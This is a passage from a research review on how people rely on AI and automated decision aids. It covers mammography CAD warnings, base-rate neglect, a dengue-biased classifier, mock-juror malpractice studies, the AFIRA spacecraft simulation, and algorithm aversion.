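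A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no detectable effect compared with a message praising the boxes. Kunar and Watson then tried a much stronger warning, which said that the boxes were often incorrect and ended "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). The comparison group read an instruction to use the boxes. People who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers outside the boxes and raised fewer false alarms over boxes on healthy tissue. They did no worse when the box was right.

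Kunar and Watson analysed these answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell images with a cancer from those without (sensitivity) from their general readiness to report a cancer (the criterion). On images with misleading boxes, the strong warning raised sensitivity and left the criterion unchanged. Because sensitivity here measures cancer detection, this does not by itself show that readers got better at spotting the aid's errors. A reader who paid less attention to every box, right or wrong, would also find more cancers outside the boxes and raise fewer false alarms inside them.

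A sceptical reader should lose some of the benefit of correct boxes, but these readers didn't. Kunar and Watson suggest that a bright red box catches the eye even when people try to ignore it. A sceptical reader would then still look inside the box and recognise any cancer there. In a further experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer, which is closer to the rate in real screening but still far above it. There, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers, and part of this effect came from people becoming less willing to report a cancer at all.

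The tissue experiments can't separate caution from discernment either. In Vicente and Matute's earlier work, people doing this task alone made errors on no more than 6% of samples. A participant who ignored the AI would therefore have caught nearly all its mistakes and made few errors when it was right. In Experiment 1, the groups made about equally few errors on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, but one would expect the same result if the figures simply led more people to look at the cells for themselves.

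Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was easy, but reply that organisations also use AI for work that people can do well, to save time or prevent fatigue. For that kind of work, a warning that gets reviewers to check the output may be useful, even if its effect is unreliable. It is less useful to reviewers who cannot spot an error even after looking carefully. Extra caution would then lead them to reject good advice along with bad. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

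## Base rates in AI-assisted diagnosis and malpractice verdicts

Accuracy figures and warnings describe the AI, but a reviewer also needs the base rate to judge a particular output. People often give the base rate too little weight once they have a specific case in front of them, a tendency psychologists call base-rate neglect.

### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 171 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told 85 of the participants that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 that it had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

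The starting odds that a description was of an engineer were 7 to 3 in the group told there were 70 engineers and 3 to 7 in the group told there were 30. The same description should multiply both odds by the same factor, so the final odds should have been 5.4 times as high in the 70-engineer group. If the 30-engineer group put a description at 50%, the 70-engineer group should have put it at about 84%. The actual averages were 50% in the 30-engineer group and 55% in the 70-engineer group.

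One description, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession. He was 30, married, able and well liked. The median answer in both groups was 50%. But when participants had to judge someone about whom they knew nothing, they correctly said 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They knew how to use the base rate but ignored it once they had a description, even an uninformative one. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and how much Jack resembles a typical engineer doesn't depend on how many engineers there are.

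Another of their experiments tested how people respond to being told how accurate such predictions usually are. Participants read sketches of five ninth-grade boys and ranked nine subjects by how likely each boy was to be studying them now, as a graduate student. Some read that students like themselves got about 55% of these predictions right, and others read 27%. The lower figure made people less confident in their first choice (56% against 70%) but had no detectable effect on their rankings. It should have moved the rankings towards the more popular subjects, because predictions should rely more on the base rate when the evidence is weak. By analogy, a reviewer who hears that an AI is unreliable might feel less sure of its diagnosis and still accept it.

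### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, reply that people reason about base rates much better when the numbers come in a suitable form. Their main example is breast cancer screening. The probability of cancer is 1%, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? They cite an earlier report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. The correct calculation is

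(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%.

The same facts are easier to handle as counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. As in the earlier table of 1,000 pieces of code, readers don't have to factor in the base rate separately, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it.

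Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested both forms on 60 students, who worked through 15 such problems. They marked an answer correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in counts. A shorter version, which gave two numbers instead of three, raised the figures to 28% and 50%. In a second, smaller experiment, writing "1% of women" instead of "a probability of 1%" did not help. The improvement seems to depend on counting whole cases from a single population.

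Later work confirms that people reason better with counts than with probabilities, but makes the effect look smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people succeeded with counts and 4% with probabilities. Physicians did better when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave them counts, answering correctly 46% of the time. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports that, among 342 students, counts mainly helped those already good with numbers.

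Counts also work badly when one test follows another, as when a second AI checks the first one's flags. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 students counts much like those in the mammogram problem. While 36% found the right answer for a single positive test, only 5% did for two positive tests in a row. For the second test, the students had to treat the 8 true positives and 95 false ones as a new population and apply the test's error rates again, which leaves about 6 true positives out of 15 positives. Many repeated their answer for one test.

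Medical training alone doesn't prevent errors in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems with the numbers in percentages. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Both groups averaged below zero, meaning confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but that comparison is based on only 30 physicians.

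Kahneman and Tversky's participants were given the base rate as a count, 30 engineers out of 100, and still neglected it. They had no count of how many engineers and how many lawyers would fit Jack's description. A developer can supply that kind of count for an AI's verdicts by checking how many of its flags were right, but nobody can supply one for a radiologist's impression that a shadow looks odd.

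A developer can also do the whole calculation for the reviewer by reporting the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive results that are wrong. In the mammogram problem, that is 95 of the 103 positive results, or 92%. A reviewer who has this figure for their own mix of cases doesn't need to combine the base rate with the test's error rates.

### An AI trained on too much dengue

An AI can also be trained on a mistaken base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 46 people in Britain decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever, a tropical disease, with help from two simple machine-learning classifiers. The researchers generated 300,000 artificial patients, a third with each disease, from symptom lists on medical websites. They trained one classifier on equal numbers of all three.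 For the other, they removed most of the cold and flu cases, so that about nine in ten of its training cases were dengue.

A model trained mostly on dengue cases learns that dengue is common as well as what it looks like. Even if a set of symptoms is ten times as typical of a cold as of dengue, dengue is still the better guess based on the training data, which contained roughly eighteen dengue cases for every cold. The model's errors therefore cluster in diseases that were rare in its training data but are common in Europe, which it mistakes for dengue.

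This can be hard to see from overall accuracy. The unbalanced model was 95% accurate on its training data, where answering "dengue" every time would have scored 90%. On new cases with about equal numbers of each disease, it was right 73% of the time and the balanced model 82%.

Participants read that colds are the most common human disease, that flu is common, and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They then diagnosed 60 patients with each model, first alone and then after seeing its advice. The researchers chose symptoms that were not enough to determine the diagnosis. They also chose 30 right and 30 wrong outputs from each model, so the models were equally accurate in the experiment and differed only in the kinds of mistakes they made.

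| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 58% | 75% |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model's repeated dengue diagnoses and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. They also conclude that people using the balanced model could tell good advice from bad. That ability was slight, since the two scores total 113% and random switching would give about 100%. For the unbalanced model the total was 87%, because people gave up a right answer for wrong advice (25%) more often than they gave up a wrong answer for right advice (12%).

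The low RAIR score may partly reflect participants' respect for the base rate they were given. They had read that dengue was very rare, but the patients came from data in which it was as common as colds, so dengue was often the correct answer. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but doing so lowered their RAIR whenever dengue was correct. Respect for the base rate would not explain why people accepted more of the wrong advice than of the right advice.

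Participants also neglected base rates before seeing any advice, choosing dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues read this as a sign that people mostly allowed for dengue's rarity. But with symptoms this vague and only six local cases in a continent, someone who applied the base rate would almost never choose dengue. Participants could, however, reasonably have assumed that an experiment with three possible answers would include a fair number of each.

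In the researchers' analysis, advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced one raised them by more than half. Over the 60 patients, people's first answers, given before they saw the model's advice on each patient, also shifted toward dengue with the unbalanced model and away from it with the balanced one. Participants thus picked up some of the unbalanced model's tendency to favor dengue while rejecting most of its corrections. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, people also kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off.

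Von Felten and colleagues describe this as an AI's bias amplifying a human one. Participants may instead have learned a new base rate. If a diagnostic tool keeps reporting dengue, a sensible person might suspect an outbreak. The evidence for the gradual change is also weaker than it looks. The researchers added that analysis after registering their plans, and it treats about 11,000 answers from 46 people as independent, which exaggerates how certain the results are.

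A single accuracy figure would not have helped these participants, since it would have been 50% for both models. Separate error statistics for each diagnosis might have helped, because the unbalanced model is strongly biased towards dengue. Its diagnosis of a cold is probably right, but its diagnosis of dengue in a patient in Europe is almost certainly wrong.

### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

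Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, go further and propose that over-reliance is itself a form of base-rate neglect. They treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence, to combine with what the reviewer already knows. If H is the hypothesis that the patient has the disease and E is the AI's positive verdict, then

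p(H given E) = recall × p(H) / [recall × p(H) + false positive rate × (1 − p(H))].

Recall is the share of patients with the disease that the AI flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags. On this account, a reviewer over-relies on the AI by ignoring p(H), the probability of disease before the AI gives its verdict. People can do this by assuming that disease and health are equally likely at the start, or by mistaking recall for the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. In the mammogram problem, the first error gives 89% and the second gives 80%, when the correct answer is 7.8%.

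Judging whether a reviewer over-relied on AI usually requires knowing whether it was wrong, which may take years to find out in decisions such as hiring. Under their proposal, Mikhaylova and colleagues could instead check whether the reviewer gave proper weight to other information. In their prototype interface, the reviewer first gives a diagnosis and its probability, then sees the AI's verdict with its recall and false positive rate, and finally sees the combined probability, with a slider that shows how the result depends on the starting estimate. They ask reviewers for the probability of the outcome instead of a confidence rating because, as the experiment with the ninth-grade boys showed, people can become less confident without changing their prediction. They report no experiment on whether the interface reduces over-reliance.

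Base-rate neglect does not work well as a general explanation of over-reliance, because it also makes people trust some outputs too little. For example, a woman whose mammogram is negative has a 99.8% probability of not having cancer, but someone who assumed even odds before the test would put it at only 82%. Base-rate neglect therefore predicts too much trust in positive results for rare conditions and too little in negative ones, which does not describe a reviewer who accepts every output. People can also over-rely when both outcomes are equally common, even though assuming even odds is then correct.

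Mikhaylova and colleagues can answer that p(H) covers everything the reviewer knows apart from the AI's verdict, including their own reading of the scan. Their interface uses p(H) this way, since reviewers see the case before giving their estimate. But this is much broader than a base rate. In the tissue experiments, people who accepted wrong labels had ignored the cells in front of them, and knowing how common the disease was would not have corrected the mistake.

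The broader reading also makes the formula less reliable, because the formula assumes that the AI's error rates don't depend on what the reviewer thinks of the case. If a blurred scan misleads both the reviewer and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies, and the interface would report too high a probability. A reviewer who neglects base rates may also do so when entering a starting estimate. The idea works best in the narrower case where an AI flags something rare and the reviewer has little other evidence.

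### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

Error statistics can also affect people who judge a reviewer's decision afterwards. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In one version, which 652 people read, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, read by 682 people, the radiologist had missed a cancer in a patient's chest, and the patient later died. The researchers randomly assigned jurors to one of five conditions:

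- The case did not mention AI.
- An AI had also missed the abnormality.
- An AI had also missed it, and jurors learned that its false omission rate was 1%.
- An AI had found the abnormality, and the radiologist had disagreed.
- An AI had found it, and jurors learned that its false discovery rate was 50%.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that 56% of jurors in the brain-bleed case sided with the patient when there was no AI. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed. It was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about a third when jurors were also told the AI's false omission rate. Learning that half of the AI's flags were false also made jurors more sympathetic to a radiologist who had overruled it. Each condition had about 130 people, so differences of less than about 12 points could easily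 be chance. The 6-point drop from 56% to 50% is therefore no good evidence that an AI that also missed the bleed protected the radiologist when jurors didn't know its error rate.

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and become more forgiving when they learn that it doesn't. This fits the 50% figure well, since overruling a flag looks less reckless if half of all flags are false. But an AI whose all-clears are right 99 times out of 100 sounds very good, so the explanation fits the 1% figure less well. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

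Jurors could easily have misread the 1%, too. Brown University describes the false omission rate as the proportion of results that the AI "incorrectly flagged as negative", which a reader could take for the share of bleeds that the AI misses. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 10 of them along with 10 healthy scans. Half of its flags are wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 50%, and 10 of the 980 scans it clears show a bleed, which is a false omission rate of about 1%. It has also missed half the bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, an AI with the same false discovery and false omission rates would miss about 8 of the 100.

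Kahneman and Tversky's participants almost ignored the base rate once they had a description, but the jurors judged a vivid and terrible mistake less harshly when given a statistic. One possible reason is that the jurors had nothing to calculate, since the rate applied directly to the kind of verdict the AI had given.

The experiment doesn't show that the statistics improved jurors' judgement, because there is no correct verdict to compare theirs with. A careful juror could even count the 50% figure against the radiologist, because an even chance of bleeding is alarming when the next step is a drug that thins the blood. Jurors also knew from the start that the bleed was real and the AI's flag was right, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether a flag is false. Jurors don't normally see the flags that radiologists correctly dismiss, because those patients have no reason to sue. The results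 are therefore about blame in hindsight, and don't show whether the same statistics would help a radiologist decide which flags to accept.

### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, an AI correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterward. Both times, the radiologist found no bleeding, the patient received the blood-thinning drug t-PA, and irreversible brain damage followed.

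When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found a breach of the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it twice, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist without AI, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough. The extra reading changed nothing for the patient, so jurors must have been crediting the procedure.

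It is unclear which part of the procedure reduced the blame. The radiologist in the second version looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the experiment did not test these separately. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

These verdicts could affect how radiologists treat AI advice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. Patients then face anxiety and extra tests. With a false discovery rate of 50%, a radiologist who never overruled a flag would send one healthy patient for follow-up for every patient who needed it.

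## Warned of failures or made to experience them

In Vicente and Matute's research, a written warning that an AI can fail had an inconsistent effect on people sorting tissue samples. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology gave engineering students a similar warning and also arranged for some of them to see an automated aid fail.

### A spacecraft with a diagnostic aid

The students ran AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits by itself, but now and then a valve blocks or a sensor breaks. A diagnostic program called AFIRA then raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. Students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which stayed visible for ten seconds at a time. They had to fit any checking around two other tasks,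 recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appeared.

The researchers scripted two kinds of failure: missed alarms, which could lead students to make omission errors, and wrong diagnoses, which could lead them to make commission errors.

### Two missed alarms in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students and analysed 23, after dropping one who had not followed instructions. All the students first learned to find faults without help, and were told that the diagnostic aid AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised with it on ten faults. For half the students, AFIRA caught all ten. For the other half it missed two, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute round how well they had detected the faults, so that they would realise what AFIRA had missed.

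The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth, was right about the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only read the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. The students who had experienced misses had already been looking up information more often while AFIRA was working properly, about 19 times a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with about 14 for the others.

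By the second missed alarm, on the thirteenth fault, the gap had almost gone (22.2% against 18.2%), probably because the warned students had by then experienced a miss during the test, as the others had in training. The gap could also have narrowed because the thirteenth fault was easier to spot, but the students who had experienced misses in training did no better on it than on the tenth.

These percentages come from very small groups, eight of ten students against two of eleven at the first miss. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 to about 80 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that the missed alarms in training had an effect, but weak evidence of how large that effect was.

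Both groups also got the warning, so the study did not compare a warning alone with experience alone. The students who only had the warning then watched AFIRA get all ten faults right, which may have persuaded them that they could ignore the warning. Bahner and colleagues had no group that got the warning without practising with the aid, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% was due to a weak warning and how much to the flawless practice. Many reviewers are in the same position as those students, because they have read that an AI makes mistakes and then seen it do well in a demonstration.

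### An effect that stayed with the kind of failure

Missed alarms in training had no detectable effect on the other kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis. At the final fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the shares were almost equal in the two groups. Each group had about a dozen people, so this result alone can't rule out a difference of 30 percentage points in either direction. But the groups also didn't differ in how thoroughly they had checked AFIRA's nine earlier diagnoses. On average, students looked at 60% of the relevant readings.

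Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment at the same laboratory that had the opposite arrangement. AFIRA gave some trainees false diagnoses but never missed a fault. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might fail. They did not look at the instruments more often when AFIRA reported no fault, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

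Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each of an aid's functions separately. They call this desirable because it is part of having the right level of trust, but it means that training has to include a failure of every function. If the same is true of reviewers of AI, a radiologist who has seen a system overlook tumours would search the unmarked parts of a scan more carefully but might still accept a wrong label on a part the system had marked. However, Muir and Moray found in a 1996 study of a simulated process that distrust of one function spread to others.

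The best support for a separate account comes from a later experiment with 45 people on another simulated process, which included both kinds of failure. Each participant trained with an aid that was always right, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them, and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those whose aid had missed faults in training relied on it far too heavily when it gave a wrong diagnosis. In a further experiment, however, 40 people trained with an aid that was right either every time or half the time, and the difference in reliability had little effect on their later performance or complacency. Experiencing failure in general may therefore prepare people less well than experiencing the particular kind of failure they meet next.

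### One wrong diagnosis at the start

The Berlin group then ran a larger experiment, in which 88 engineering students received a wrong diagnosis at the end of their session. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) both report it. The researchers told all the students that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, AFIRA also misdiagnosed the first fault. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one, which gave four groups of 22.

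| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Only eleven people made the error, so the difference between 20.4% and 4.5% is barely statistically significant (p is about .05 in an exact test). Most of the difference comes from people who had seen AFIRA fail shortly before. After 20 correct diagnoses, the error counts were three and two, which is no evidence either way about whether the protection lasts.

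The students' checking is better evidence that it does. Across the longer session, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others looked at 92.0%. This gap did not shrink detectably over two hours, even though the first group's trust in AFIRA slowly recovered. Measuring only trust would have suggested that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

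*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent people from favouring an automated aid's output over other evidence. The Berlin results fit this claim if "prevent" means "eliminate". An early failure seems to have made commission errors rarer, but two people still made such an error.

In these experiments, more checking should have affected not just how many diagnoses the students accepted, but also how well they distinguished correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because the instrument readings unambiguously contradicted every wrong diagnosis and the students had spent hours learning to read them.

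### Three routes to a wrong repair

In an earlier experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that many students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked it. Of the 56 students, 14 worked without an aid and 42 had one of three versions of AFIRA, which was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Although the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check, 18 of the 42 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of those 18, 11 had looked at every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since only one of the 14 students without an aid got it wrong.

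Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, while those who missed it worked at their usual pace.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the instruments had shown. The eleven who accepted it had reached the error by three routes:

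- Six had not looked at all the readings they needed.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had looked, could report the contrary evidence, and followed AFIRA anyway. He could give no clear reason.

Reichenbach and colleagues call the second route a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Three of those four students said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right, when it was much lower. By comparison, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall every reading they had checked.

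The students' memories are imperfect evidence, because the questions came after the decision. A student who had accepted the diagnosis could have worked out what the nitrogen flow must have been and mistaken this for a memory. But the reading times in the earlier experiment, which don't depend on memory, also suggest that people looked without taking in what they saw.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of such errors, distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows an automated cue without consulting easily available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. The article associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with an unwarranted transfer of trust to the machine. Six of the Berlin students fit the weak form and one fits the strong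 form. The other four fit neither, because they consulted the evidence but were apparently unaware of what it showed. Calling these four negligent seems harsh, since they had done the checks the experimenters asked for.

A hospital or software company that logs whether reviewers open the relevant evidence would count these four as careful. Telling them to check the evidence wouldn't help, because they already did.

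### Described risks and experienced risks

Research on gambling may explain why ten good results would outweigh a clear warning. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students chose between pairs of options for small amounts of money. Half read a description of each option with its probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

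One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, students who read a description tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who learned from experience tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

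Small samples explain much of it. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Across all problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Later presses also counted for more than earlier ones. The results in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half, and a rare outcome is unlikely to be among the most recent results.

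Researchers disagree about whether the gap has more than one cause. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it is due to sampling error, meaning that people didn't see the rare outcome often enough, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Barron and Ursino argue that people also give rare outcomes too little weight for other reasons. The results for the gamble with the 32-point loss fit Fox and Hadar's view. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 (46%) who saw it at least as often as expected did. That is fairly close to the rate among students who read the probabilities, 36% of whom took it. The groups are too small to settle the matter.

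How to prepare reviewers depends on whether they have simply seen too few of an AI's outputs or also discount the rare failures they have seen. A long, representative record of outputs would correct their view only if the small sample is the whole problem.

These results are consistent with the Berlin experiments, where the effect of experience depended on what students saw. Those who saw AFIRA fail became more watchful, while those who saw no failures behaved as if failures hardly ever happened, like the button-pressers who never saw the loss. However, the Berlin warning gave no probability, and the students who got it also had experience of the aid. The gambling experiment gave people either a description or experience, never both, so it can't show which has more influence when the two conflict.

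### Twenty cases without an error

Suppose an AI is wrong about 2% of its outputs, at random, and each reviewer has checked 20 of them and would recognise any error. The chance that a reviewer has seen no errors is

0.98 to the power 20 = 0.67.

About two in three reviewers have therefore seen a perfect record. Another 27% have seen exactly one error, which looks like an error rate of 5%, and the remaining 6% have seen two or more, which looks like 10% or higher. These observed rates average 2% across reviewers, but no individual reviewer has seen a rate of 2%, because 20 cases cannot produce one. Two colleagues could easily disagree about the same AI after a week of working with it.

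A run of 20 outputs without an error is also weak evidence that an AI is reliable. An AI with a 10% error rate would produce such a run 12% of the time. A reviewer would have to check 149 outputs from the AI with the 2% rate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

This makes realistic practice a poor way to teach people about rare failures. If AFIRA had missed 2% of faults at random, 82% of trainees would have seen no misses in their ten practice faults. Bahner and colleagues avoided this by planting two misses, but a trainee who took those ten faults as a fair sample would conclude that AFIRA misses one in five. The exaggeration was slight, because AFIRA missed two of the 14 faults in their test, but it would be large for an aid that almost never failed. A trainer who plants failures should therefore also state the true error rate.

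Telling people an aid's false-alarm rate may help keep their own standard of evidence steady, which is a different benefit from making them check more. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people looked for underwater mines with an automated aid that gave either few or many false alarms. The experimenters told some of them the false-alarm rate and left the others to learn it through use. The uninformed group's readiness to report a mine changed with the aid's false-alarm rate, while the informed group's stayed roughly the same. The informed group also trusted the aid more.

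For doctors, experience may work better than statistics. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Weber, Böckenholt, Hilton and Wallace in which doctors used base rates properly when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they read them as numbers. Common conditions turn up often enough for a doctor to learn their frequency this way, but an AI's rare failures don't.

### Failures of newer systems

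Nobody seems to have repeated the Berlin comparison with a modern AI system. A few experiments cover parts of it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The pattern resembles the Berlin students' behaviour after a clean record and shows that professionals can be misled too. But every reader began with ten correct suggestions, so the study can't show whether an early failure would have protected them, or how much the good start contributed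 to the errors.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work on easier or harder diagram tasks with a generative AI whose output contained errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The researchers were surprised that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The Berlin experiments raise the further question of whether these people would also get better at catching the particular kind of error they had seen.

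The timing of failures may also matter. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), trust depended on how reliable an automated aid was at the start and did not follow later changes in its reliability, even though participants had immediate feedback on their performance. The gambling students, by contrast, gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. Ratings of trust and choices between gambles are different measures, and in Berlin, too, participants' trust did not match their checking. There is therefore some support for planting a failure near the start of training, but Manzey and colleagues point out that laboratory sessions compress into a few hours what takes months or years at work.

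## One remembered error: how it is weighed and how long it lasts

The Berlin researchers planted failures in training because students who had seen an aid fail checked it more. But a failure can also put people off an AI that is more accurate than they are. A reviewer who then ignores it and works alone loses that extra accuracy.

### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, measured this effect in five studies. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They forecast each real past student's success, as a percentile among classmates, from details such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1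 for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The largest study, with 1,036 people, had the same four groups but a different task, ranking US states by how many airline passengers departed from them. It had ten practice forecasts and one that counted for pay. Two reanalyses of the public data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people in each group who chose the model.

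| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model, student task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Every group would have done better to choose the model. Among people who saw both the model's practice forecasts and their own, the model's were off by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for their own. In the airline task, the model was off by about 4 ranks and people by about 8. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform them, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage people from relying on their own forecasts.

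In another of the studies, 354 people bet on either the model's forecasts or a stranger's. They too chose the model less often if they had seen it perform, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Seeing the model perform cut the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24% in the student task, but only from 57% to 43% in the airline task. The airline model's much larger advantage over people may have reduced the effect, but the participants and the payment rule also differed.

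### Lower trust, closer to the truth

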